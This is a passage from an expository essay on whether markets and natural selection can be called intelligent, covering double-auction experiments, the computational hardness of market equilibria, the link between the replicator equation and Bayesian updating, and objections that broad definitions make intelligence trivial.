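Markets do worse when people buy things to resell them. In 1988 Vernon Smith and two colleagues began a series of experiments with shares that pay dividends for a fixed number of rounds and then become worthless. For example, a share that pays an average of 24 cents in each of 15 rounds is worth about $3.60 at the start and loses 24 cents of value every round. Traders could work this out, but the price often rose far above the share's value and then crashed.

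*Asset price bubbles and crashes with near-zero-intelligence traders* (Unver, 2006) put slightly modified random traders into the same markets, and they also produced bubbles and crashes. So traders don't need greed or panic to produce a bubble, or cleverness to make an auction efficient.

Bubbles count against the idea that a price always sums up what traders know. Every trader may know what the dividends are worth and still pay more, hoping to resell at a higher price. Rising prices then encourage more buying, and similar positive feedback can keep an ant colony on the longer of two paths. Bubbles don't prove that markets lack intelligence, though, since intelligent people also make bad investments.

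### Prices that are hard to compute

Anyone who could see all the cards in Smith's auction could find the equilibrium price in a minute. They would rank the buyers from the highest limit down and the sellers from the lowest limit up, then pair them off until a buyer's limit fell below a seller's. But none of the traders could see all the cards, which is the problem Hayek described.

With many goods, the calculation becomes hard, because the price of tin affects the demand for aluminum, which affects the demand for electricity, and so on. In 1954 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that, under certain conditions, some set of prices balances supply and demand for every good at once, but they did not provide a fast way to find those prices.

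Computer scientists have since compared this problem with others in a class called PPAD. A PPAD problem is like a huge collection of paths that never branch. You are given the start of one path, so you know that it ends somewhere, and the end of any path is a solution. But the path may have more steps than any computer could follow, and no one knows a shortcut that always works. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) describes several kinds of market in which finding equilibrium prices is as hard as any problem in the class. *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities* (2009) covers one of them, in which the benefit people get from one good doesn't depend on how much they have of the others.

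The problem can be hard even when an approximate answer is acceptable. *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (2026) proves that, in one standard model, it remains PPAD-hard for any permitted error below 1/11, or about 9%.

These results limit what markets can do because a computer could simulate a market. If each trader followed a rule that a computer could run quickly, and trading always reached equilibrium quickly, then simulating the traders would be a fast way to compute equilibrium prices. Most computer scientists believe no fast way exists. If they are right, markets of this kind can't always reach equilibrium quickly.

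The hardness results concern the worst cases, and equilibria may be easier to find in real economies. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson grants that the economic relevance of the hardness results is debatable, but says the same of the theorems that an equilibrium exists. He argues that anyone who cites those theorems in favor of free markets should also consider how hard an equilibrium is to find. That is a fair reply to an economist who assumes that markets are in equilibrium, but it doesn't affect Hayek much, since he considered equilibrium analysis only a useful preliminary to studying how people with partial knowledge adjust to change.

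The difficulty of computing an equilibrium also doesn't show that markets are unintelligent. People can't solve every PPAD problem quickly either, and we still consider them intelligent.

### Does a market have a goal?

On a goal-achievement definition, a market can be intelligent only if it has a goal. Smith proposed a candidate, which he called virtual rent. It is the total gain people would make at a price $P$ if everyone who wanted to trade at that price could:

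$$R(P) = \sum_{\text{buyers}} \max(0,\, v-P) \;+ \sum_{\text{sellers}} \max(0,\, P-c)$$

With the three buyers and three sellers above, $R$ is 12 dollars at any price between 4 and 8, 13 dollars at a price of 3 or 9, and 15 dollars at a price of 2 or 10. Virtual rent is always lowest at equilibrium, so Smith described a competitive market as seeking to minimize it.

The economist Paul Samuelson had already called a similar quantity artificial, because no competitor in the market knows or cares about it. Smith thought virtual rent was more meaningful, but he also compared it to the heat loss that electric circuits minimize. The comparison weakens his case, because if minimizing something were enough for having a goal, the copper tracks used to find the shortest path through a maze would have one too.

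A market's response to disturbances is better evidence of a goal. In one experiment, Smith handed out new cards partway through, which raised the equilibrium price from about $3.13 to $3.45. The average price rose to $3.68 in the next round and then fell to $3.52. A thermostat responds to an open window through similar feedback, since buyers who miss out at a low price have a reason to bid more. But nothing in the auction stores the equilibrium price the way a thermostat's dial stores the target temperature. Only Smith, who knew what was on all the cards, could calculate how far the traders were from equilibrium.

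Efficiency, the economist's usual measure of a market's success, is even harder to treat as the market's own aim. Sunder notes that it doesn't measure how the gains are distributed. The 12 dollars count the same whether Ann and Bob get nearly all of them or Dee and Eli do. Someone concerned about equality would score the market differently, and the owner of an exchange might care only about fees. Sunder suggests that double auctions may have spread because they helped the people who used them. That would be more reason to call efficiency the purpose of auctions, but it would still be a purpose they serve for their users, as a thermostat does for a householder.

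A firm has a stronger claim to goals of its own. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their book *Group Agency* (2011), argue that a group can be an agent if it has a way of forming collective judgments and aims that are reasonably consistent, and of acting on them. Majority voting is not always enough. Suppose that three directors agree to build a factory only if there is enough demand and enough money:

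| Director | Enough demand? | Enough money? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each director's own answers are consistent. The board could fix this by voting only on demand and money and accepting whatever conclusion follows. It would then build the factory, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. Because the board has a procedure for keeping its judgments consistent and can act on the result, the decision belongs to the firm in a way that an average of three guesses doesn't belong to the guessers as a group.

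Arbitrage helps keep market prices consistent. If contracts on the only two candidates in an election cost 60 and 45 cents, a trader can sell both for $1.05 and pay out only $1 after the election. These trades push the two prices toward a total of $1. But the traders want the five-cent profit, and nobody has to accept the resulting prices as a judgment or act on them for the market as a whole. A company's board can judge that demand and money are sufficient and order a factory, whereas each company in a market decides for itself whether to use less tin when it becomes scarce.

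## Natural selection: how far the mathematics matches learning

Schull (1990), a psychologist, argued in *Are species intelligent?* that scientists might gain by considering species intelligent, even though a species has no central body to keep its judgments consistent. He started from an analogy between learning in organisms and evolution in species. Both adapt by processing information, and people already credit animals and computers with intelligence for doing so. Biologists had also begun to treat a species as one individual, spread over a region and a stretch of time, so the supposed intelligence could belong to that individual.

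Schull compared species with animals by using the biologist Sewall Wright's "adaptive landscape", an imaginary map on which each point is a combination of genes and the height is its fitness, the average number of offspring it leaves. Selection moves a population uphill, so the population can get stuck on a low hill even when a higher one is nearby. Wright thought that a species divided into small, partly isolated groups could escape, because chance would carry some groups across the valley between hills and the successful ones would spread. Schull included selection between such groups among his reasons for thinking that species compare very favorably with intelligent animals.

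The journal printed 22 commentaries, which PhilArchive lists. James Kalat titled his "Analogy without homology". Biologists call two traits homologous if they come from a common ancestor, like a human arm and a bat's wing, and analogous if they merely do similar jobs, like the wings of bats and insects. Evolution and learning are at most analogous. But so are a computer's problem-solving and a person's, so anyone who counts machines as intelligent can't exclude species for this reason. Elisabeth Lloyd, in her title, accused Schull of setting up "neo-Darwinian straw men". If ordinary evolutionary theory already explains how species adapt, calling them intelligent may explain nothing further. Kim Sterelny discussed the comparison between learning and selection, on which Schull's case depends. Robert Sternberg titled his commentary "Of cockroaches as kings", and later had to explain why well-adapted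 cockroaches aren't especially intelligent.

Schull titled his reply "Not a yes or no question". That is reasonable if intelligence has several aspects and comes in degrees, but we still need to specify in which respects evolution resembles learning, and how closely. In some respects the resemblance is exact.

### One generation of selection and one coin toss

Suppose that a population contains several types of organism, each of which breeds true. Its makeup in the next generation follows the replicator equation, on the left below. On the right is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence:

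$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\, w_i}{\bar{w}} \qquad\qquad P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\, P(E \mid H_i)}{P(E)}$$

- $x_i$ is type $i$'s share of the population, and $x_i'$ is its share one generation later. They correspond to $P(H_i)$ and $P(H_i \mid E)$, the probabilities of hypothesis $i$ before and after the evidence $E$.
- $w_i$ is the type's fitness. It corresponds to the likelihood $P(E \mid H_i)$, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.
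- $\bar{w}$ is the population's average fitness. It corresponds to $P(E)$, the overall probability of the evidence.

If two types start with equal shares and have fitnesses of 1.2 and 1.0, the average fitness is 1.1. The fitter type's share becomes 0.5 × 1.2 / 1.1, or 54.5%, and the other's falls to 45.5%.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be biased so that it lands heads 60% of the time. Someone tosses it and gets heads. The likelihoods are 0.6 for the biased coin and 0.5 for the fair one, the overall probability of heads is 0.55, and the probability that the coin is biased rises to 54.5%. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) points out that only the ratio between fitnesses affects the shares. The ratio of 1.2 to 1.0 is the same as 0.6 to 0.5, so the calculations match even though a fitness of 1.2 can't be a probability. After ten generations the fitter type has 86% of the population,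 and after ten heads in a row the probability of bias is also 86%.

Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently discovered the match between Bayesian updating and the replicator equation. Both treat Bayesian updating as a special case of the replicator equation, which also allows a type's fitness to depend on how common the other types are. Bayesian updating has no such dependence, since the chance of heads from a biased coin doesn't change with how strongly anyone suspects the bias.

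In some cases, each type's share of the population carries information about the world. Suppose a desert plant's seeds survive only if they are prepared for the kind of year that comes. One type prepares 60% of its seeds for a wet year and 40% for a dry one, and another prepares half for each. Their fitnesses are in the ratio 60 to 50 in a wet year and 40 to 50 in a dry one. If the two types start out equally common, the first type's share will always equal the probability that a statistician who had watched the same weather would give to "60% of years are wet" as against "half are". If a type leaves more offspring only because it has better teeth, it is harder to say which hypothesis's probability its share would represent.

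### Mutation

The replicator equation can't create a type that isn't already there, just as Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. Shalizi describes Bayesian updating as selection without variation. In evolution, new types come from mutation. In *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, Iacovacci (2026) objects that the match between the two equations holds only for pure selection in infinite populations.

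Mutation among known types has a counterpart in statistics. Suppose that after selection, one in ten offspring of each type mutates into the other type. The fitter type's share then drops from 54.5% to 53.6%. A gambler who thought there was a one in ten chance that someone had swapped the biased coin for the fair one, or the reverse, would make the same correction. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) showed that selection with mutation corresponds to this sort of calculation, in which the correct hypothesis may change between observations. However, the gambler has to know beforehand which coins are possible, while evolution starts without a list of possible animals.

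Iacovacci prefers to compare evolution with an experiment. A mutant offspring is like a patient who gets a drug, and its unmutated parent is like an untreated patient. The treatment is assigned at random because point mutations occur, to a first approximation, without regard to whether they help. If the offspring leaves more descendants than the parent, the mutation spreads. Iacovacci works this out for organisms that reproduce asexually in a stable environment. The comparison explains why selection can separate mutations that cause success from those that merely accompany it. But in a drug trial someone draws a conclusion and can apply it to other patients, while selection only produces more copies of the mutant.

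### The same equation in a rock

Campbell (2016) argues in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* that natural selection is literally Bayesian inference, because any process that involves a Bayesian update is Bayesian inference by definition. On this view, inference isn't confined to human minds.

Many other things also meet this definition. Suppose a rock contains equal numbers of atoms of two radioactive isotopes, and 60% of one and 50% of the other survive the next thousand years. The longer-lived isotope will then make up 54.5% of the surviving atoms, by the same arithmetic as before, but nobody would say that the rock has inferred anything. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) notes that the replicator equation also describes agents that learn by trial and error. Since the equation fits learners, populations and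 rocks, we can't use it to determine which of them are intelligent.

The theorems that link selection with information need no biological assumptions, so Harper regards them as mathematical facts that happen to model evolution. To find something more like learning, we have to look at what selection can achieve.

### What selection could learn in a reasonable time

Even random guessing will find a good design given unlimited time. In 2009 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked what selection could find with a limited population and a limited number of generations.

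In his model, an organism has to respond to many situations, for example by making a protein when certain chemicals are present. A rule gives the best response to each situation, and the organism's score is how well its responses match the rule on average. Each generation, the organism produces a limited number of mutants, and selection keeps one that scores well on a limited sample of situations. A family of rules is "evolvable" if this process can get close to any rule in the family without the required population or number of generations growing unmanageably as the rules become more complicated.

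Valiant had earlier defined a standard for machine learning called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". A PAC learner sees examples with the right answers and must find a rule that is very likely to be nearly right. *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013), a survey of Valiant's paper, explains why anything evolvable is also PAC-learnable. Not everything PAC-learnable is evolvable. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) recounts Vitaly Feldman's proof that selection can do exactly as much as a learner that sees no examples and can only ask how well a proposed rule correlates with the right answers.

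That is a severe handicap in learning some rules. Suppose there are a hundred signals, all combinations of them are equally common, and the best response is to act whenever an odd number of ten particular signals are on. A mutant that tracks nine of the ten correctly will be right half the time, the same as a mutant that tosses a coin, so selection doesn't favor the first over the second. A student with a few hundred worked examples could find the ten signals by algebra.

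Other rules are evolvable, and *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) gives evidence that evolvability is more versatile than researchers had suspected. But its equivalence proof shows only that some way of generating mutants would work for each learnable family of rules. Because a mathematician can design the mutations to suit the problem, biologists would still have to find out whether real DNA mutates in anything like the required way.

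### Genes as players in a game

Valiant's model leaves out sexual reproduction, which breaks up successful combinations of genes in every generation. Chastain, Livnat and colleagues found that sexual populations follow a well-known learning algorithm called multiplicative weights. They published this result in *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012) and developed it further in 2014.

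*A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems* explains the algorithm using the example of an investor who listens to several experts. The investor gives each expert a weight. Each day, the investor multiplies that weight by 1.01 if the expert was right or by 0.99 if the expert was wrong, then rescales all the weights to keep their total constant. Over time, most of the weight goes to the reliable experts.

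Chastain and colleagues treat each gene as a player in a game. Its possible moves are its alleles, the different versions of the gene, and an allele's share of the population is the probability that the gene plays it. All the genes receive the same payoff, which depends on the fitness of the combination. An allele's share changes as follows:

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\,(1 + s\, m_i)}{1 + s\, \bar{m}}$$

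- $x_i$ is the allele's share now, and $x_i'$ is its share in the next generation.
- $s$ is the strength of selection. Every combination's fitness lies between $1-s$ and $1+s$.
- $m_i$ is the allele's "mixability", which measures how well it does on average with the partners it currently meets. An allele whose average fitness is $1+s$ has a mixability of 1.
- $\bar{m}$ is the average mixability of all the gene's alleles.

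Suppose that one gene has alleles $a_1$ and $a_2$, another has $b_1$ and $b_2$, and the combinations have these fitnesses:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| $a_2$ | 0.99 | 1.005 |

The best combination is $a_1$ with $b_1$. But if only 20% of organisms carry $a_1$ and 20% carry $b_1$, $a_1$ is usually paired with $b_2$, and its average fitness is 0.994, compared with 1.002 for $a_2$. So $a_1$ falls from 20% to 19.87% in one generation, $b_1$ falls in the same way, and the population ends up with a fitness of 1.005. Without sex, organisms with both $a_1$ and $b_1$ would have passed on the combination intact and eventually taken over.

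The proof assumes weak selection, an infinite population, random mating and no mutation. It also assumes that the alleles of different genes occur together only as often as chance would predict. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, point out that selection itself makes some alleles occur together more often than that, so they prove a more general version of the match that needs neither this assumption nor weak selection.

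The 2014 paper concluded from the match that selection maximizes the sum of the alleles' past successes and a measure of diversity. Meir and Parkes were less impressed by this conclusion than by the match itself. They show that it follows merely from the population settling down, wherever it settles. *Game changing mutation* adds that the 2014 paper did not show that the population settles down at all or that its fitness keeps rising.

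The word "learning" also suggests more than the algorithm needs. Mathematicians measure its performance by "regret", the difference between what a player earned and what the best single move would have earned. *Making the most of potential* says one can interpret the algorithm as regretting the weight it gave to moves with below-average returns. Genes can't feel regret. Organisms that carry a poor allele have fewer offspring, and the division in the formula then lowers that allele's frequency.

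### Development that generalizes

A learner should also be able to cope with situations it hasn't met before. Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, argue that evolution can do this, and that this ability might explain how it produces apparently intelligent designs. The University of Southampton announced the idea to the public in *Is evolution more intelligent than we thought?* (2016).

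Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, distinguish improving a solution from improving a model of good solutions. Selection that lengthens a giraffe's neck improves a solution. Selection can also improve a model by changing how genes regulate one another as an embryo develops, and so which traits tend to vary together. If long front legs have always gone with long back legs, selection may favor a connection between genes that makes one mutation lengthen all four. Watson and colleagues report that these connections evolve in the same way that connections in simple artificial neural networks change during training.

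Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested this in a simulation of insect-like creatures. Antennae, forewings, hindwings and a tail could each be present or absent, and from the possible combinations the researchers chose a family of eight body plans. They let the population evolve in three environments, each of which favored one of the eight, and switched between them at regular intervals. Then they started embryos from random states to see which adults would develop:

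| Conditions during evolution | Body plans that developed |
|---|---|
| New environment every 2 generations | One compromise, which no environment had favored |
| New environment every 2 million generations | The first two favored plans |
| New environment every 40,000 generations | All three favored plans and, less often, three others from the family |
| New environment every 20,000 generations, with a cost for each connection between genes | All eight plans |

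In the third case, the population had mostly memorized its past, which machine learning researchers call overfitting. They often correct it by penalizing complicated models, and penalizing each connection worked here too, but when the penalty was too high, the population learned nothing. In *Facilitated Variation*, an earlier simulation study of logic circuits and RNA molecules, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) also found that populations adapted rapidly to new combinations of old subgoals.

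This resembles intelligence more than the match with Bayes' rule does, because a rock can't produce five body plans it has never had. It also weakens one of Pei Wang's reasons for excluding evolution, that variations arise without regard to experience. The mutations in the simulation are random, but development turns them into bodies that reflect what succeeded before. Wang could still exclude evolution because the learning takes many lifetimes.

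Kouvaris and colleagues emphasize that none of this requires foresight. The population did well with the five new plans because they combined the same parts as the old ones. Its past evolution would not have helped it in an environment that favored a sixth leg. The same limit applies to any learner, though people can sometimes tell that a situation is unlike anything they have experienced.

It is also debatable whether selection itself produces the ability to solve problems. Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025), in *Evolution by natural induction*, describe networks whose connections give way slightly under stress, like old springs. Occasional disturbances cause such a network to reorganize itself in the way a neural network learns associations. It can then solve difficult problems, although nothing in it reproduces or dies. *Evolution by natural induction* therefore suggests attributing the ability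 to the network even where selection adjusts the connections.

### Blind, shortsighted and slow

Mutations don't occur in response to an organism's needs, and people who deny that natural selection is intelligent often cite this blindness. Human problem-solving can also begin with blind attempts. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (Wasserman, 2025) compares natural selection with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's account of learning, in which an animal varies its behavior and rewards strengthen whatever works. Both processes can produce results that look planned.

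Engineers can find out how much undirected mutation hinders a search by replacing the mutations and keeping the selection. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model receives a computer program together with earlier attempts and their scores, and proposes changes. Automatic tests score the new versions, and the better ones go into later rounds. The proposals draw on what the model has learned about programming, so far fewer of them are useless than if the system changed characters at random. If this search seems more intelligent than natural selection, the reason must be how it generates variation, because it selects in much the same way.

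Selection also can't favor a change that lowers fitness now but leads to higher fitness later. In the example with two genes, a breeder who knew the four fitnesses would raise the shares of $a_1$ and $b_1$, even though this lowered average fitness for a while, until the best combination could spread by itself. Selection lowers those shares instead. Wright's small groups might cross the valley by luck, but the higher fitness on the other side wouldn't cause the crossing.

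Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought evolution was too slow to be called intelligent. In *Intelligence*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, an imaginary critic points out that coral animals build structures larger than the pyramids. Minsky answers that corals use solutions that evolved and don't work out how to build a reef, any more than a bird discovers how to fly. The critic then asks whether evolution must be intelligent, since it solved those problems. Minsky says no, because people also use the word "intelligence" to emphasize swiftness and efficiency, and evolution is too slow to fit that use.

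As a report of how people talk, this seems right. But slowness in years can't be the whole objection, because Kouvaris and colleagues ran 24 million generations on a computer, and hardly anyone would call their simulation intelligent for finishing sooner. Inefficiency is a better complaint. In the 2007 essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used standard results from population genetics to show how inefficient selection is. A new mutation that increases fitness by a fraction $s$ has a chance of only about $2s$ of spreading at all. If it does spread through a population of $N$, it takes about this many generations:

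$$\frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

A person who notices a 3% improvement can copy it the same day, but a mutation with a 3% advantage disappears 94% of the time. When it succeeds, it takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, or about 19,000 years if each generation lasts 25 years.

Yudkowsky considers natural selection a powerful optimization process because it reliably produces things as improbable as eyes, but he holds that it has no mind and doesn't plan. He can therefore explain the eye without calling its cause intelligent. On this view, optimizing isn't enough for intelligence, so anyone who agrees with him has to say what else is needed.

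### Whether fitness is anyone's goal

An optimization process doesn't need a goal of its own, but on a goal-achievement definition an intelligent system does. The usual candidate for natural selection is fitness. The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher gave the best reason for this in 1930, with what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In its simplest form, it states that if each type has a fixed fitness, selection never lowers the average. Iacovacci adds the effect of mutation:

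$$\Delta \bar{w} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}[w\,\tau]}{\bar{w}}$$

- $\Delta \bar{w}$ is the change in average fitness from one generation to the next.
- $\mathrm{Var}(w)$ is the variance of fitness, a measure of how much organisms differ in it. It can't be negative.
- $\tau$ is the average effect of mutation on the fitness of a parent's offspring.
- $\mathrm{E}[w\,\tau]$ is the average of $w$ times $\tau$ over the population.

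If half the organisms have a fitness of 1.2 and half have a fitness of 1.0, the variance is 0.01, so selection alone raises the average from 1.1 to about 1.109. If one in ten offspring mutates into the other type, the average rises only to about 1.107. If every organism already has a fitness of 1.2, selection has no effect, and the same mutation rate lowers the average to 1.18.

That fall is due to mutation, but selection alone can also lower average fitness when one type's success harms the others. Suppose that trees in a forest compete for light. Short trees have a fitness of $1 + x$, where $x$ is the share of trees that are short, and tall trees always have 0.1 more because they get more light. When 90% of the trees are short, the fitnesses are 1.9 and 2.0, and the average is 1.91. One generation of selection reduces the short trees' share to 89.5% and the average to 1.906. Eventually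 all the trees are tall, with a fitness of 1.1, although a forest of short trees would have had 2.0. If a harsher climate then took 0.2 from every tree's fitness, the tall forest would die out, while the number of trees in a short forest would have kept growing.

The shares follow the replicator equation at every step. So if the goal of selection is the highest average fitness, selection can move a population steadily away from it. Sexual reproduction can have a similar effect even when fitnesses are fixed because, as Meir and Parkes note, Fisher's result isn't guaranteed when fitness depends on several genes.

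Treating the spread of fitter types as evolution's goal doesn't show that evolution is intelligent. "Fitter" means leaving more offspring, so selection meets that goal by definition, whatever its abilities. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* avoids the problem by describing evolution as a blind process that learns without agency or goals. That position is consistent, but it doesn't make evolution intelligent if intelligence is defined as achieving goals.

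In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways biologists use the language of goals. They may treat an organism as an agent, as when they ask what a bird gains by laying fewer eggs, or they may treat selection itself as an agent, "Mother Nature", who chooses among designs. Okasha defends the first use, within limits, and is much more doubtful about the second. Treating an organism as an agent makes sense to the extent that its parts work toward the same end, which they usually do because they survive and reproduce together. But a part can also spread at the organism's expense. Some male mice carry a stretch of DNA that impairs sperm that lack it, so most of their offspring inherit it, rather than the usual half, although two copies of it can kill or sterilize a mouse.

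A bird can also behave as if it wanted fitness without wanting it. It looks for food, avoids hawks and feeds its chicks, and birds that did these things well left more descendants. The bird can fail to reach these goals and can pursue them in more than one way. Selection explains why the bird has these goals, but selection doesn't need to have them itself, just as an engineer can build a thermostat without wanting the room at 20 °C.

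## The charge that broad definitions make intelligence trivial

On a generous reading, a thermostat, a slime mold, a market and natural selection each meet some broad definition of intelligence. Critics conclude that such definitions are trivial, but they mean different things by this. The universality charge is that everything meets the definition, even a rock. The redundancy charge is that "intelligent" ends up meaning no more than existing scientific terms such as "adaptive" or "cognitive". The lost-contrast charge is that the definition no longer explains why researchers study people and AI systems together but exclude thermostats. One charge can apply to a definition when another does not. For example, defining "intelligent" as "alive" would exclude rocks but would be redundant.

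### A goal for every rock

A utility function expresses a goal by giving every possible course of events a number, with higher numbers for better ones. For any system, it is easy to write a utility function that the system maximizes. Let $\pi$ be the rule that describes what the system does in each situation, and let $h$ be a complete history of what happens to it and what it does. Then define:

$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one that } \pi \text{ gives} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

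A system that follows $\pi$ gets 1, the maximum, whatever happens around it, so it maximizes $U_\pi$. This holds for any $\pi$, so every system maximizes a utility function of this kind.

A rock on a hillside stays where it is until something pushes it hard enough, and then it rolls. The rock always maximizes a function that assigns 1 to this behavior and 0 to any other, such as floating away. It also maximizes a function that assigns 0 to everything, since no behavior could score higher. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, add that one could credit a rock with the goal of "convincing all observers that it is a rock".

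The same construction has come up in a debate about whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals. Rohin Shah argued that showing an AI maximizes some utility function doesn't show that it is goal-directed. Grace (2021) restates the argument with a creature that only twitches on the ground. The creature maximizes a function that assigns 1 to whatever it does. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends the argument to every object in the universe, including those that behave at random, by assigning 1 to each object's actual effects.

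Definitions based on adaptation have a similar problem. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A rock, for instance, gets warmer when the sun comes out. Any learner can also be described as a fixed rule that takes its whole past and gives its next action, which makes it look rigid. "Adaptive" therefore excludes nothing until someone says which changes count. Pei Wang counts only changes that use past experience to deal with new situations.

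One way to answer the universality charge is to choose the goal before looking at the behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes a function that equals +1 if a mouse gets the cheese and −1 otherwise, and measures how well the assumption that the mouse is pursuing this goal predicts its moves. Measuring success alone would not be enough because, as *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out, random behavior and the best possible behavior are the same for a stone that can't move. The 2024 measure handles the simplest case of this kind by giving a score of zero for any goal the system can't affect.

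The other way to keep a broad definition from becoming trivial is to allow only simple goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behavior if the utility function applies to whole histories. Such a function for a rock contains a full description of what the rock does, so nobody can write it down without already knowing how the rock behaves. "Keep the room near 20 °C" is much shorter, and we can use it to predict what the heater will do when someone opens a window. *Agents and Devices* (2018) observes that "reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve of a falling stone's path, so it is a poor goal for the stone.

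Abel and colleagues reply that any such restriction needs a principle for separating meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary. Calling it arbitrary seems too strong, because people can compare principles by how much they help with prediction, which Abel and colleagues themselves suggest as a possible standard.

The objection that everything would count as intelligent defeats a definition that requires only that a system achieve some goal. It is much weaker against Legg and Hutter's definition, which adds up a system's performance over all environments instead of picking one that suits it. A rock would do well in an environment that rewards lying still, but the total also includes an about equally simple environment that rewards only movement, where the rock would earn nothing.

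### Whether the word adds anything

Coelho Mollo asks what scientists would gain if everyone agreed to exclude rocks and call every adaptive system slightly intelligent. He requires a notion of intelligence to be epistemically distinctive, meaning that it helps scientists explain, measure or classify something their other concepts don't cover. It need not correspond to a natural kind, a grouping that reflects a real division in the world, but it can't be another name for cognition.

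That is why Coelho Mollo sees little to gain from calling bacteria slightly intelligent. Supporters of the broad notion could add distinctions, for example between the intelligence of a bacterium and that of a crow. But he thinks those distinctions would then be the useful part, and the broad notion would differ only in terminology from one that counts only things above a threshold as intelligent.

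Every definition makes two expressions equivalent, so equivalence alone doesn't make a definition bad. It becomes a problem when scientists already have a word for the same thing. If Trewavas's statement that life itself is intelligent is true by definition, "intelligent" adds nothing to "alive". If he means that every living thing meets some independent standard, such as learning from experience, the statement is informative but could be false, and the failed attempt to repeat the pea experiment would count against it.

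Chen raises a related objection, that adaptation is a result of intelligence, not intelligence itself. Requiring success in many environments doesn't solve this, Chen argues, because some viruses infect several host species, tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, and jumping spiders use different movements to catch different prey. The spider is a poor example, because people usually call that sort of flexibility clever.

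The tardigrade is a better example, because its tough body can carry it through conditions that no clever choice would help it survive. This counts against definitions that measure adaptation by survival. But in Legg and Hutter's formula an agent is only a rule for choosing actions, so the tardigrade's body is part of the environment, and any other rule in the same body would survive freezing just as well.

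A concept can apply to almost everything and still be useful. Specks of dust and planets all have mass, and physicists need the concept because the amount matters. An object with twice the mass needs twice the force for the same acceleration. Among people, intelligence test scores predict academic performance, as Legg and Hutter note. To be useful, a scale of intelligence that ran from bacteria to people would likewise have to predict how well slime molds, ant colonies and computer programs did on tasks outside the test.

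Biologists have measured slime molds by their crossing times and tube lengths, and ant colonies by the nests they choose, but these measurements don't share a scale. The comparison with mass therefore shows only that a broad notion of intelligence could be useful. For now, the redundancy charge is strongest against definitions that count every adaptive system as intelligent without specifying degrees of intelligence.

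### Scoring a thermostat

Psychologists and AI researchers seem to study people, rats and computer programs for something they have in common. If that is intelligence, and thermostats have it too, it is puzzling that AI researchers take so little interest in thermostats. Wang's definition avoids the puzzle by excluding ordinary thermostats. Legg and Hutter can answer that thermostats have too little intelligence to be interesting, just as basketball scouts look for tall people even though everyone has a height.

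An invented example shows how a scale could produce this result. In each of 100 rounds, a lamp shows "cold" or "warm" at random, and the system turns a switch on or off. The right choice earns a point and the wrong one loses a point. The score is the average per round, so random choices have an expected score of 0. Legg and Hutter's rewards don't include penalties, but adding them here makes the scores easier to compare.

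The thermostat turns the switch on when the lamp shows "cold" and off when it shows "warm". The learner turns the switch on the first time each reading appears. From then on, it turns the switch on for that reading if doing so earned a point the first time, and off if doing so lost a point.

There are four environments, which differ in what they reward. Their description lengths are invented too, and each extra bit halves the weight:

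| What earns a point | Length in bits | Weight | Thermostat's expected score | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always off | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.96 |
| On when cold, off when warm | 4 | 1/16 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| On when warm, off when cold | 5 | 1/32 | −1.00 | 0.98 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.03 | 0.58 |

When "off" always wins, for example, the learner makes one mistake with each reading. It wins 98 rounds and loses 2, for an average of 0.96.

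The thermostat does slightly better than the learner in the environment that resembles a heated house, because the learner makes mistakes while finding out what to do. The thermostat gains nothing in the two simplest environments and does as badly as possible when the rewards are reversed. Its total is about a nineteenth of the learner's, although the learner is also very simple. Someone could therefore call the thermostat intelligent and still explain, by its low total, why AI researchers ignore it. This explanation isn't possible under a definition that only sorts systems into intelligent and unintelligent.

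### The choice of reference machine

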